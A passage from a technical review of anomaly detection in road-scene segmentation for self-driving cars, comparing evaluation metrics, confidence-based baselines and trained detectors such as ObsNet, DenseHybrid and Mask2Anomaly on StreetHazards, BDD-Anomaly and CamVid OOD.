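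Even when AUPR is averaged over images, those with large anomalies have more influence, because guessing scores higher on them. This may explain an odd result reported by Hendrycks and colleagues. They write that all their methods did substantially better than chance, but on BDD-Anomaly their own autoencoder has an AUPR of 0.7%, below the 1% or so expected from guessing. Its AUROC is 64.0%, well above chance. This could happen if the autoencoder did worst on the images with the largest anomalies, which have the most influence on average AUPR but no extra influence on average AUROC. For instance, a train with large, smooth sides might be easy to reproduce and so get a low anomaly score.

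Recall is undefined for an image without anomalies, so researchers who average per-image scores have to leave such images out. This makes no difference in these three test sets if every image contains an anomaly, but it would in ordinary driving footage, where most images contain none and anything flagged in those images is a false alarm.

### Pixels or whole objects

A car needs to detect small objects as well as large ones, especially those that look small only because they are far away. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) points out that pixel measures may not penalise a detector for missing a small anomaly. Chan and colleagues address this by scoring components, which are connected patches of anomaly pixels, and counting each patch once, whatever its size.

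They first choose the threshold that gives the best balance of precision and recall across pixels. For each real patch k, they then measure how well the flagged patches cover it:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ F| / |(k ∪ F) \ A|

F contains all the flagged patches that touch k, and A contains the pixels of the other real anomalies. The vertical bars give the number of pixels, and the backslash means "leaving out". Without A, this would be the usual intersection over union. Leaving out A keeps the score from dropping when a flagged patch also covers a neighbouring anomaly. Anomaly k counts as found if sIoU is above a chosen limit.

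For each flagged patch, they also calculate the share of its pixels that lie on real anomalies, called the positive predictive value. If that share is no higher than the limit, the patch is a false alarm. A single score, F1, combines the results:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of real patches found, FN is the number missed, and FP is the number of false patches. The final score is the average F1 over limits from 0.25 to 0.75.

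Suppose two 10,000-pixel cows stand close together on a road, with a 600-pixel dog further away. The detector flags one patch of 20,200 pixels that covers both cows and the gap between them. It also flags an 800-pixel shadow and misses the dog. Pixel recall is 97% and pixel precision is 95%, which looks excellent. For each cow, sIoU is 10,000 / 10,200, or 0.98, so both count as found. But the detector misses one of three animals and raises one false alarm, so F1 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%.

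Real detectors show a similar gap. On Chan and colleagues' anomaly images, the best method in their first round of tests had a pixel AUPR of 85.5%, but with the limit at 0.5 it missed 115 of the 262 anomalies and produced 421 false patches. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In the results that Besnier and colleagues list, the same method leads ObsNet by ten points on AUPR but trails it by 16 points on average F1 (28.7% against 45.1%).

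Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, object that sIoU groups anomalies together. They want detectors to separate the objects because this helps a car anticipate how a scene might change. Two cows, for example, can walk in different directions. Their main score is also called AP, but it compares each predicted object with a single real one, using ordinary intersection over union and limits from 50% to 95%. The patch over the two cows scores only 49.5% against each, so it would count as a false alarm and both cows would count as missed. The best of the three existing methods they tested scored 25.2%.

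Chan and colleagues argue that finding every anomalous region matters more in driving than outlining each object precisely. That seems right for deciding whether to brake, since a car should stop for the cows whether it detects one obstacle or two. Separate outlines become useful when the car has to predict where the animals will go.

Researchers could apply component scores to all three datasets because the labels mark every anomaly pixel. In BDD-Anomaly, however, a patch of these pixels does not always match a single object.

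### What to check before comparing two papers

Two papers can agree on all of these choices and still report different scores for the same method, because the score also depends on the segmentation network. Galesso and colleagues report an AUPR of 14.8% for softmax confidence on StreetHazards using a transformer, a newer type of network. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained 6.6% with an older type. An improvement of a few points over a published score may therefore come from a better network rather than a better way of detecting anomalies. The safest comparisons are between methods that one group ran on the same network with the same scoring code.

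For scores from different papers, these are the main points to check:

- **Test images:** Both papers should use the same version of BDD-Anomaly.
- **Positive class:** If anomalies are rare, an AUPR well above the AUROC means that the majority of pixels are the positives.
- **Ordinary mistakes:** Some papers count only anomalies as targets, while others include every mislabelled pixel.
- **Void pixels:** Counting them as ordinary can add many false alarms.
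- **Averaging:** A score averaged over images can differ greatly from one calculated on pooled pixels.
- **Unit:** "AP" can refer to pixels, outlined objects or boxes.
- **Network and training data:** Both papers should use the same segmentation network, and the same outside images if they use any.

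## How well do an ordinary network's own outputs reveal unfamiliar objects?

A segmentation network computes logits and probabilities for every pixel, and these can also serve as anomaly scores with almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested how well this works on StreetHazards and the three-class version of BDD-Anomaly, comparing six methods, most of which use only the network's own outputs.

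### Six ways to score a pixel

| Method | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | the largest class probability, with its sign reversed |
| Maximum logit | the largest logit, with its sign reversed |
| Background class | the probability of the background class |
| Dropout | the variation in the class probabilities over several runs with random parts of the network switched off |
| Confidence branch | a low value of an extra output trained to predict confidence |
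| Autoencoder | the error in a second network's copy of the image |

Papers often call softmax confidence "maximum softmax probability" (MSP) and the maximum logit "MaxLogit". For every method except the autoencoder, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a segmentation network called PSPNet for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). Its encoder, a ResNet-101, turns the image into features, and its decoder turns the features into a label for each pixel. The autoencoder is a separate four-layer U-Net, which they trained for 10 epochs to compress street images and rebuild them.

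Dropout is normally a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step. The dropout detector keeps it on during testing and runs the network several times on the same image. If the probability of "vehicle" at a pixel varies between 10% and 90% across runs, the pixel gets a high anomaly score. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated the variance of each class's probability across the runs and averaged it over the classes.

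The confidence branch gives each pixel a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction in proportion to 1 − c, and adds a penalty of −λ log c for low confidence. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 20%, the loss at full confidence is −log 0.2, or 1.61. At a confidence of 0.5, the mixed probability is 60%, so the loss falls to 0.51, plus a penalty of 0.07 at the starting value of λ = 0.1. If the correct class already has a probability of 99%, the penalty is larger than the reduction in loss from mixing. The branch therefore learns to output low confidence where the network tends to be wrong.

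### The results

All figures are percentages, and lower is better only for FPR95.

| Method | StreetHazards FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33.7 | 87.7 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 87.7 | 3.7 |
| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 65.7 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 85.6 | 3.9 |
| Background class | 69.0 | 58.6 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 79.4 | 69.9 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 90.8 | 4.3 |
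| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 66.1 | 2.2 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 0.7 |
| Maximum logit | 26.5 | 89.3 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 92.6 | 5.4 |

The maximum logit has the best value in every column. When both methods detect 95% of the anomaly pixels, it produces 43% fewer false alarms than softmax confidence on BDD-Anomaly and 21% fewer on StreetHazards. At that detection rate, it still wrongly flags more than a quarter of the ordinary pixels in StreetHazards.

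Dropout, which compares runs of a single network with different units switched off, has the second-highest AUPR on StreetHazards but the second-worst FPR95. It probably ranks some hazard pixels near the top and others near the bottom, so a threshold that catches 95% of them flags most of the street. Methods based on disagreement can also miss a hazard completely. Galesso and colleagues show a StreetHazards image in which a network confidently labels an oversized telephone as a car. Five networks that they trained separately mostly agree on that label, so comparing their outputs reveals almost nothing. Dropout runs could agree on a wrong label in the same way.

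The confidence branch nearly matches softmax confidence on BDD-Anomaly but does far worse on StreetHazards. Besnier and colleagues point out that methods that learn from a network's mistakes have few examples to learn from when the network labels its training images accurately. This could explain the StreetHazards result if the rendered training towns are easy to label.

### Why the background class and the autoencoder did badly

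The background class contains whatever the other classes leave out, which need not look unusual. In StreetHazards it presumably includes the sky. A well-trained network would give sky pixels a background probability near 100%, ranking them as more anomalous than most hazards. If sky made up a fifth of the ordinary pixels and ranked above every hazard, AUROC could not exceed 80%, however well the method handled the rest of the image.

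Besnier and colleagues obtained a similar result using the probability of the void or background class. Its AUROC was lower than that of softmax confidence by 3.0 points on CamVid OOD, 7.3 on StreetHazards and 4.8 on BDD-Anomaly.

The autoencoder method relies on a different assumption, that a network trained to copy ordinary streets will copy unfamiliar objects badly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this approach works for brain scans and factory products, where normal images look much alike. Street scenes vary more in layout and light. An autoencoder can therefore make large errors on ordinary details such as leaves and railings, yet copy a smooth, plain object such as a refrigerator fairly well. In their example images, the copying error did not separate the hazards well from the rest of the scene.

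The autoencoder's one advantage is that it can avoid the false alarms along object boundaries that affect softmax confidence and the maximum logit. It compares colours instead of class scores, so it does not flag a pixel just because the pixel lies on the boundary between two classes.

### Why the maximum logit helps at boundaries

An invented example with three classes (road, sidewalk and vehicle) shows the difference between the two scores.

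| Pixel | Logits | Largest probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (10, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 10 |
| Boundary of road and sidewalk | (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar object | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3 |

Softmax confidence ranks the boundary pixel as the most suspicious because its largest probability is the lowest of the three. A threshold that catches the unfamiliar object must flag every pixel whose largest probability is 0.91 or less, which includes the boundary. With the maximum logit, any threshold between 3 and 10 flags the object but neither ordinary pixel.

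Softmax confidence can be written so that the reason is visible:

p_max = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_max))

The sum runs over all classes except the one with the largest logit, z_max. The formula depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability is low when two classes both have high logits, and high when one class has a weak logit but the others are much weaker. The maximum logit depends only on the top class's score. It would therefore separate the parked car from the bear, whose logits differed by five points in every class, even though softmax gave both 93.6%.

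Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that at many boundaries, one class's logit falls as another's rises. Across a kerb, for example, the road logit falls while the sidewalk logit rises, and the larger of the two may stay about the same. In their example images, the maximum logit flags fewer outlines of ordinary objects than softmax confidence does, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure how many of the false alarms lie on boundaries.

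The maximum logit was originally proposed for a different problem, which arises in networks with hundreds of classes. Softmax spreads the probability of a familiar object over several similar classes, which makes the object look unfamiliar. With the 365 classes of Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. With the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, a small image collection, it raised AUROC by only 0.14 points. StreetHazards has 12 known classes and BDD-Anomaly has about 15, so the number of classes probably explains little of the gain there. Boundaries between objects are a more likely cause, since every street image contains many of them.

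Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy more closely, does not solve the boundary problem. Dividing the logits in the example by two leaves confidence at the boundary at 0.50 and lowers it for the unfamiliar object to 0.69, so softmax still ranks them in the wrong order. When Besnier and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the three datasets, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy shrank by 30% to 55%, but AUROC rose by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Their comparison does not include the maximum logit, so it does not show whether that score also helps on CamVid OOD.

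### When the maximum logit fails

The example works because the unfamiliar object has low logits. A motorcycle that closely resembles a car might have logits of (0, 0, 10), and both methods would miss it. If it looks partly like a car and partly like a pedestrian, two logits may be about equally high. The softmax method would flag it, because the largest probability is only about 0.50, but the maximum logit method would miss it. Ignoring ties between classes removes the maximum logit method's false alarms at boundaries, but it can also make the method miss unfamiliar objects that resemble more than one known class.

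Ordinary objects can also have low logits. Suppose the largest logit is usually about 12 for road pixels but only about 5 for poles, which are thin and rare. An unfamiliar object that the network labels as road with a logit of 7 then looks safer than an ordinary pole. According to *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025), such differences between classes make the maximum logit less reliable, and Jung and colleagues proposed standardised max logits as a remedy. *Prior2Former* (2025) describes the calculation. For each class c, it takes every training pixel where c has the largest logit, and computes the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of those logits. A test pixel then gets:

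standardised logit = (z_max − μ_c) / σ_c

With standard deviations of 2 for road and 1 for pole, the unfamiliar object has a standardised logit of −2.5 and the ordinary pole has 0, which restores the right order. Published results on real photographs are mixed. Galesso and colleagues list an FPR95 of 21.5% for standardised logits on Lost and Found, compared with 37.5% for the plain maximum logit of their own network. On RoadAnomaly, standardised logits do worse, at 49.7% compared with 39.0%. The networks may differ, so these comparisons are rough.

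A more basic weakness of the maximum logit is that training does not directly control the size of the logits. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probability of the correct class, and adding the same number to every logit leaves that probability unchanged. A network could therefore have high logits on unfamiliar objects and low ones on roads without increasing its training loss. The maximum logit works only to the extent that trained networks happen to give familiar pixels larger logits, which can vary between networks.

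### The same scores on other networks

Galesso and colleagues tested softmax confidence and the maximum logit again on both datasets in 2022, using several networks. They also tested entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all classes:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

If the largest probability is 0.5, entropy is 0.69 when one other class has the remaining half and 1.04 when two classes share it equally. Entropy can therefore separate some boundaries, where two classes share the probability, from objects that resemble many classes a little. But it fails in the invented example, where it is higher for the boundary (0.69) than for the unfamiliar object (0.37).

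The table gives percentage scores for single, unmodified networks, in the order softmax confidence, entropy and maximum logit. DeepLabV3 and PSPNet are convolutional networks with a ResNet-50 encoder, and Lawin is a transformer.

| Dataset and network | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, DeepLabV3 | 9.1 / 11.9 / 13.6 | 22.4 / 22.1 / 23.3 |
| StreetHazards, PSPNet | 9.7 / 12.3 / 13.4 | 22.0 / 21.8 / 27.7 |
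| StreetHazards, Lawin | 14.8 / 18.2 / 21.1 | 21.5 / 20.8 / 18.8 |
| BDD-Anomaly, DeepLabV3 | 7.0 / 10.2 / 10.7 | 22.5 / 20.6 / 15.6 |
| BDD-Anomaly, PSPNet | 6.8 / 9.9 / 10.7 | 23.6 / 21.7 / 16.8 |
| BDD-Anomaly, Lawin | 7.5 / 10.9 / 8.2 | 20.0 / 17.8 / 24.3 |

The maximum logit has a higher AUPR than softmax confidence in all six rows but a lower FPR95 in only three. It raises more false alarms than softmax confidence with both convolutional networks on StreetHazards and with the transformer on BDD-Anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the maximum logit is better on every measure therefore depends on the network. Entropy gives smaller gains in most rows, but it beats softmax confidence on both measures in all six, so it is the safer replacement for someone who cannot test both on labelled anomalies.

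AUPR and FPR95 can lead to different conclusions about a method because FPR95 depends on the anomaly pixels that are hardest to catch. If 6% of anomaly pixels have high logits, the threshold has to drop far enough to catch some of those, while AUPR still reflects how well the method ranks the other 94%.

On BDD-Anomaly, the unmodified transformer did worse than DeepLabV3 only with the maximum logit. With softmax and entropy, it did slightly better on both measures. Galesso and colleagues suggest that the transformer did worse because the anomalies are small and it divides the image into patches, but that cannot fully explain a difference that appears with only one score. The results suggest that the size of the transformer's logits carries less information about unfamiliar objects on this dataset.

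Two recent benchmarks still use these scores as baselines, but neither re-tests them on CamVid OOD, StreetHazards or BDD-Anomaly. *DriveOSS* tests softmax confidence and the maximum logit on three-dimensional anomaly segmentation, and *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) applies the maximum logit and dropout to lidar scans.

### Why dropout trails softmax confidence in one paper and beats it in another

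On StreetHazards, dropout's AUROC is 17.8 points lower than softmax confidence's in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper but 11.4 points higher in Besnier and colleagues' paper. The two groups used the same test images but did several other things differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Besnier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | PSPNet with ResNet-101 | Bayesian SegNet |
| Dropout score | variance of the class probabilities | entropy of the average probabilities over 50 runs |
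| Pixels to find | anomalies | anomalies and, almost certainly, ordinary mistakes |
| StreetHazards AUROC, dropout and softmax | 69.9% and 87.7% | 92.2% and 80.8% |
| BDD-Anomaly AUROC, dropout and softmax | 90.8% and 87.7% | 82.6% and 80.1% |

Of the two dropout scores, variance measures how much the runs disagree, while the entropy of their average prediction also reflects uncertainty that all the runs share. Suppose every run gives a pixel probabilities of 50% road and 50% sidewalk. The variance is zero because the runs agree, but the entropy is 0.69. If half the runs instead give 100% road and the other half 100% sidewalk, the entropy is unchanged but the variance is high. A hazard that looks equally ambiguous in every run therefore gets the lowest possible variance score, although entropy and even plain softmax confidence would flag it. This could explain much of dropout's poor result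 in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Besnier and colleagues' comparison also changes two things at once. Their softmax baseline runs the network once and uses the largest probability, while their dropout method runs it 50 times and uses entropy. Galesso and colleagues found that entropy improves on softmax confidence even without dropout, so some of dropout's lead may come from using entropy.

Besnier and colleagues' choice of target pixels also favours dropout. Networks often mislabel pixels at ambiguous boundaries, so flagging those pixels counts as a success if ordinary mistakes are targets, but as a false alarm if only anomalies are. On the original CamVid images, which have no pasted animals, dropout scored 88.5% and softmax 84.4%. Adding the animals widened the gap from 4.1 to 6.9 points, so more than half of dropout's lead on CamVid OOD could exist without any unfamiliar objects.

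Dropout's lead over softmax also depends on the network. On BDD-Anomaly, it shrank from 2.5 points to 0.6 when Besnier and colleagues replaced SegNet with the more modern DeepLab v3+. Besnier and colleagues also list results for Chan and colleagues' benchmark, where only anomaly pixels are positives. There, the AUPR is 28.9% for dropout and 28.0% for softmax.

These comparisons make the reversal less surprising, but they don't show how much each difference contributes to it on StreetHazards. To find out, a researcher could train both networks with dropout, calculate both dropout scores from the same runs, and evaluate them once with only hazards as targets and once with ordinary mistakes included.

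Dropout would be hard to use in a car even if it were clearly better. Galesso and colleagues estimated that one run of PSPNet takes 107 milliseconds on a graphics card. Fifty runs, one after another, would take more than five seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 74 metres in that time. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* reduces the computation by running only the decoder 50 times. Entropy and the maximum logit need only one run of the network.

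## How much does it help to train a detector for the task?

Softmax confidence, entropy and the maximum logit come from networks that learned only to label familiar classes. A detector trained to find unfamiliar objects should do better, but those objects are by definition missing from its training data. Researchers therefore train on substitutes, and trained detectors differ mainly in which substitute they use. Besnier and colleagues' ObsNet, which they tested on all three datasets, uses slightly altered street images.

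### Learning from another network's mistakes

ObsNet has the same structure as the segmentation network it checks, and gives each pixel a probability o that its label is wrong. If e is 1 for a wrongly labelled pixel and 0 for a correct one, the loss is:

loss = −e log o − (1 − e) log(1 − o)

An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is wrong and 2.30 if the label is right. Training with this loss updates only ObsNet. The segmentation network stays frozen, so its labels do not change.

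To give ObsNet more mistakes to learn from, Besnier and colleagues disturb a randomly shaped patch of each image:

disturbed image = image + ε × sign(∇L) × Ω

Here ∇L shows how the segmentation loss L changes with each colour value. The sign keeps only the direction of that change, ε sets how far each value moves, and Ω is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The disturbance is so faint that it has to be magnified to be seen (25 times in the paper), but it makes the network mislabel the patch. An unfamiliar object also produces a mislabelled region with a definite outline, so the patches can stand in for unfamiliar objects.

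The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with ordinary labelling mistakes included in the scoring. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Dropout, 50 runs | ObsNet without patches | ObsNet with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | 65.4 | 49.3 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| StreetHazards | 65.5 | 45.7 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| BDD-Anomaly, two classes | 63.5 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.3 |

Without the patches, ObsNet does worse than dropout on all three datasets, so its lead comes from the extra training examples they provide. Its AUPR is above 96% on all three, but only because correctly labelled pixels count as the positives. The disturbance needs to be local. On CamVid OOD, disturbing the whole image lowered FPR95 only to about 52%. Square patches did nearly as well as random shapes.

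ObsNet's access to the segmentation network's internal signals matters even more. Without that access, and without patches, FPR95 on CamVid OOD rose from 54.2% to 81.3%. Removing the image raised FPR95 only to 57.0%.

ObsNet is 21 times faster than 50 dropout runs on the same graphics card, but it still roughly doubles the computation and memory needed for segmentation. Besnier and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ideal for real-time use. They also tried using the disturbed images to make the segmentation network itself more robust. On CamVid OOD, the share of pixels it labelled correctly fell from 81.8% to 73.9%, which supports leaving that network unchanged.

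### Why the patches barely help on BDD-Anomaly

The patches lower FPR95 by 9.6 points on CamVid OOD but by only 2.1 on BDD-Anomaly, and Besnier and colleagues do not explain the difference. Nine of the eleven methods they tested on BDD-Anomaly score between 60.3% and 63.5%. The gain is probably smaller there partly because ordinary mistakes outnumber anomaly pixels by about 12 to one, and training on patches that imitate unknown objects may do little to help ObsNet detect a mistake on a blurred kerb.

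But they cannot be the whole reason. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) retested ObsNet with a newer segmentation network and counted only anomalies as targets. In this test, the patches lowered FPR95 on StreetHazards from 16.7% to 15.8% but raised it on BDD-Anomaly from 19.5% to 21.7%.

The patches may suit pasted objects best, because a disturbed patch ends abruptly at its outline, as a pasted animal does. In the original results, the gain is largest for pasted animals, smaller for rendered hazards and smallest for real motorcycles and trains. This pattern is consistent with that explanation, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. Besnier and colleagues also used a stronger disturbance for CamVid OOD (ε = 0.02) than for the other two datasets (ε = 0.001).

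### Generating the strange objects

Hariat and colleagues replaced the patches with generated objects. Their system, Robusta, turns a label map into a realistic street image. They add the outline of an unfamiliar object, such as a bear or a rock, to the map and give it a known label ("car" for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly), because the generator only has labels for known classes. Robusta then draws an object in that place, and ObsNet trains on the result. The method needs outlines of strange objects but no photographs of them.

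Ordinary image generators tend to produce smeared or broken pictures from such maps, so Hariat and colleagues built their own. One network draws a coarse image and a second refines it. Both run only during training, so they don't slow the finished detector.

| Detector | StreetHazards AUPR | StreetHazards FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.9 | 35.7 | 4.5 | 28.8 |
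| ObsNet without patches | 10.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| ObsNet with patches | 10.9 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| ObsNet with generated images | 15.6 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

ObsNet scores best in every column with the generated images, and the gain is largest on BDD-Anomaly, where the patches helped least. On that dataset, both older versions of ObsNet have a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence, which is better, but also a much lower AUPR, which is worse. ObsNet learns to flag every kind of mistake, so ordinary mistakes probably fill the top of its ranking, above the motorcycles.

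The advantage does not hold on every test. Hariat and colleagues also used the generated images to train a simpler detector that only separates strange objects from everything else. On real photographs of anomalies, it did worse than ObsNet with patches on AUPR (70.3% against 75.4%) and FPR95 (45.3% against 26.7%), but slightly better at finding whole objects, with an average F1 of 48.2% against 45.1%.

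### Borrowing objects from other photographs

Many detectors train on real objects from unrelated photo collections, such as sofas and zebras, an approach called outlier exposure. A car is unlikely to meet these particular objects, but a detector that learns to flag them may also flag other objects that are not on its class list.

*DenseHybrid* pastes objects from ADE20k, a collection of labelled everyday scenes, into street images and trains two outputs on them. The first is the probability P that a pixel belongs to a pasted object. The second combines the pixel's logits z₁ to z_K into one number, which training pushes up on ordinary pixels and down on pasted ones. The anomaly score is:

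score = ln P − ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Using the first output alone would be risky, because a detector that has only learned to separate streets from stand-ins can miss an object that resembles neither. The second output helps with such objects, as an invented example shows. An ordinary road pixel with logits of (10, 0, 0) and a P of 1% scores −14.6. An unfamiliar object with logits of (3, 0, 0) scores −3.8 if it looks enough like the stand-ins for P to be 50%. If it looks nothing like them and P is only 1%, it still scores −7.7, well above the road.

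Combining the two outputs worked better than using either alone in tests on photographs of small objects on German roads. The first output alone had an AUPR of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The second alone had 60.5% and 7.4%, and the two together had 63.8% and 6.1%. The extra computation takes 2.8 milliseconds for a two-megapixel image.

On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid has an AUPR of 30.2% and an FPR95 of 13.0%. *Maskomaly* also lists a version trained without outside photographs, which has an AUPR of 19.7% and an FPR95 of 17.4%. By that comparison, the outside photographs account for about a third of DenseHybrid's AUPR. They do not help every method, though. Another detector trained with them in DenseHybrid's comparison has an AUPR of 19.7% but an FPR95 of 56.2%, twice that of softmax confidence.

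### Keeping the segmentation network intact

Training a segmentation network on stand-ins can make it worse at its original job. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measured losses of 0.95 and 1.27 points of mean intersection over union on Cityscapes for two earlier methods. They avoid the loss by freezing the network and attaching a small module. The module's output is added to the network's features just before the last stage assigns class scores:

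class scores = last stage(original features + module output)

The module learns to leave the network's labels unchanged on ordinary pixels, and to change the features on objects pasted from COCO so that the scores for every known class fall. The car can use the original labels for driving and the altered scores only to warn of unfamiliar objects.

Liu and colleagues add a second training goal to reduce false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings. It pulls the features of ordinary pixels together and pushes them away from those of the stand-ins, which appear both on streets and in their original photographs. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs, this lowered FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%, compared with 68.2% for softmax confidence.

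### Scoring regions instead of single pixels

The detectors above judge each pixel more or less on its own, which produces many false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects. A newer kind of segmentation network first proposes a set of masks, each covering one region, and then gives every mask a class. A pixel's score for class k adds up the votes of all N masks:

score_k = Σ (probability that mask n is class k) × (degree to which mask n covers the pixel)

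*Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) calculates a pixel's anomaly score as one minus its highest class score. A pixel that no mask covers with high confidence has a low score for every class, so its anomaly score is high.

A mask network has to be adapted to detect anomalies well. An earlier version of the paper, *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), reports that an unmodified mask network had an AUPR of 10.6% and an FPR95 of 89% on small road objects. Its attention is limited to the region each mask covers, so it can miss an anomaly in the background. Extending attention to the background raised AUPR to 32.4% and lowered FPR95 to 26.0%, without training on any stand-ins. The full method, which also trains on pasted COCO objects and removes warnings in regions such as sky and buildings, reached an AUPR of 69.4% and an FPR95 of 9.5%.

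That last step assumes that an anomaly is a separate object, usually on the road. It could discard a real hazard that the network has confidently labelled as part of a building, and many of the hazards in StreetHazards are in places where this might happen. Rai and colleagues omit the step for that dataset.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, suggest a different score for the same type of network, based on the idea that an unknown object is one that every class rejects:

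anomaly score = −Σ tanh(score_k)

The tanh function limits how much any one class contributes to the anomaly score. Suppose a pixel in the middle of a road has a class score of 0.95 for road, and one on the kerb has 0.5 each for road and sidewalk. Their anomaly scores are −0.74 and −0.92, so the kerb is rated less anomalous than the road. An unknown object with two class scores of 0.05 gets −0.10. A method that used only the largest class score would have rated the kerb more anomalous than the road. Nayal and colleagues retrain just 0.21% of the network's parameters, using pasted COCO objects.

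### Is the rest of the street still labelled correctly?

A car needs to know where the road and the pedestrians are as well as where the anomalies are. *DenseHybrid*'s score for the two StreetHazards test towns, the open-set mean IoU, covers both. Once the flagged pixels have lost their ordinary labels, each known class k gets:

open-IoU_k = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that keep the correct label k. FN is the number of pixels of class k that are given another label or wrongly flagged as anomalies, and FP is the number of all other pixels labelled k, including those of missed hazards. The open-set mean IoU averages the resulting IoU over the known classes. A perfect anomaly detector would leave it equal to the ordinary mean IoU, so the gap between the two measures how much detection errors lower the score.

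Suppose a street has 1,000 vehicle pixels. The network labels 900 of them correctly and also labels 100 other pixels as vehicle, so the ordinary IoU is 900 / 1,100, or 82%. The detector then wrongly flags 90 of the correct pixels as unfamiliar and misses 50 hazard pixels that the network labelled as vehicle. True positives fall to 810, false negatives rise to 190 and false positives rise to 150, so the open IoU is 810 / 1,150, or 70%.

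| Detector on StreetHazards | AUPR | FPR95 | Ordinary mean IoU | Open-set mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7.5 | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| Maximum logit | 11.6 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 58.1 | 14.9 | 72.3 | 59.8 |

Result listings also give 56.3% for residual pattern learning, but that figure is unconfirmed because Liu and colleagues' main results are for benchmarks other than StreetHazards.

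Mask2Anomaly beats DenseHybrid by 14 points on the open-set score, but it also leads by 9.3 points in ordinary segmentation because it uses a larger, more modern network. The gap between the ordinary and open-set scores is 12.5 points for Mask2Anomaly and 17.2 for DenseHybrid, a difference of only 4.7 points.

FPR95 did not improve between the two. At the threshold that catches 95% of hazard pixels, Mask2Anomaly flags more than 130,000 ordinary pixels in an average image of 1,280 by 720. Its much higher AUPR means that more of the pixels it ranks highest are hazards, but doesn't show that the hardest hazards have become easier to find. *Maskomaly*, which also uses a mask network but trains on neither StreetHazards nor outside objects, has an AUPR of 23.5% and an FPR95 of 19.6%.

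Better segmentation does not guarantee a better open-set score. Rai and colleagues found that RbA labelled the known classes in StreetHazards well but did poorly on the anomaly and open-set measures. *DriveOSS* reports a similar mismatch in three-dimensional data, where neither ordinary accuracy nor AUPR-style ranking reliably predicted the open-set result. One method's open-set score was 18 points below its ordinary score.

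### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Some recent detectors start from large models that have already learned general visual features, and change as little of them as possible. In *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes*, Rai, Mancini and colleagues (2025) freeze a large vision transformer and add trainable modules with two streams of features, one for the known classes and one for anything else. The detector combines the two streams' scores, treating a low score from the first and a high score from the second as signs of an unfamiliar object.

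Freezing the model seems to help. In a comparison using a small version of the transformer, retraining the whole model gave an average AUPR of 54.4% and an FPR95 of 39.5%, while keeping it frozen and using the two-stream modules gave 68.9% and 25.9%. The proposed explanation is that full retraining distorts what the model had already learned.

The large version averaged an AUPR of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 6.8% over five test sets. On the same five, Mask2Anomaly averaged 79.3% and 7.7%, and DenseHybrid averaged 64.0% and 17.0%. The large version trains 38% fewer parameters than the largest competing model. Its gain over DenseHybrid, which dates from 2022, is clear, but its gain over Mask2Anomaly is fairly small, and RbA scored about seven points of AUPR higher than the new method on small road obstacles.

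None of the five test sets is CamVid OOD, StreetHazards or BDD-Anomaly. *SAFe* (2026), a detector that combines feature measurements over whole image segments, was also tested on other datasets, namely Chan and colleagues' benchmark, OoDIS and a newer collection called ISSU. The strongest StreetHazards figures above therefore come from a design first published in 2023, and they do not show what a current pretrained model could achieve there.

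Vision-language models provide another kind of outside knowledge. Yan and Elger's 2026 detector uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Such a model can compare an unlabelled region with a written description, such as "an animal on the road", even if the driving dataset has no animals. Using one also makes it much harder to say what the detector has never learned about.

### Were the test objects in the training data all along?

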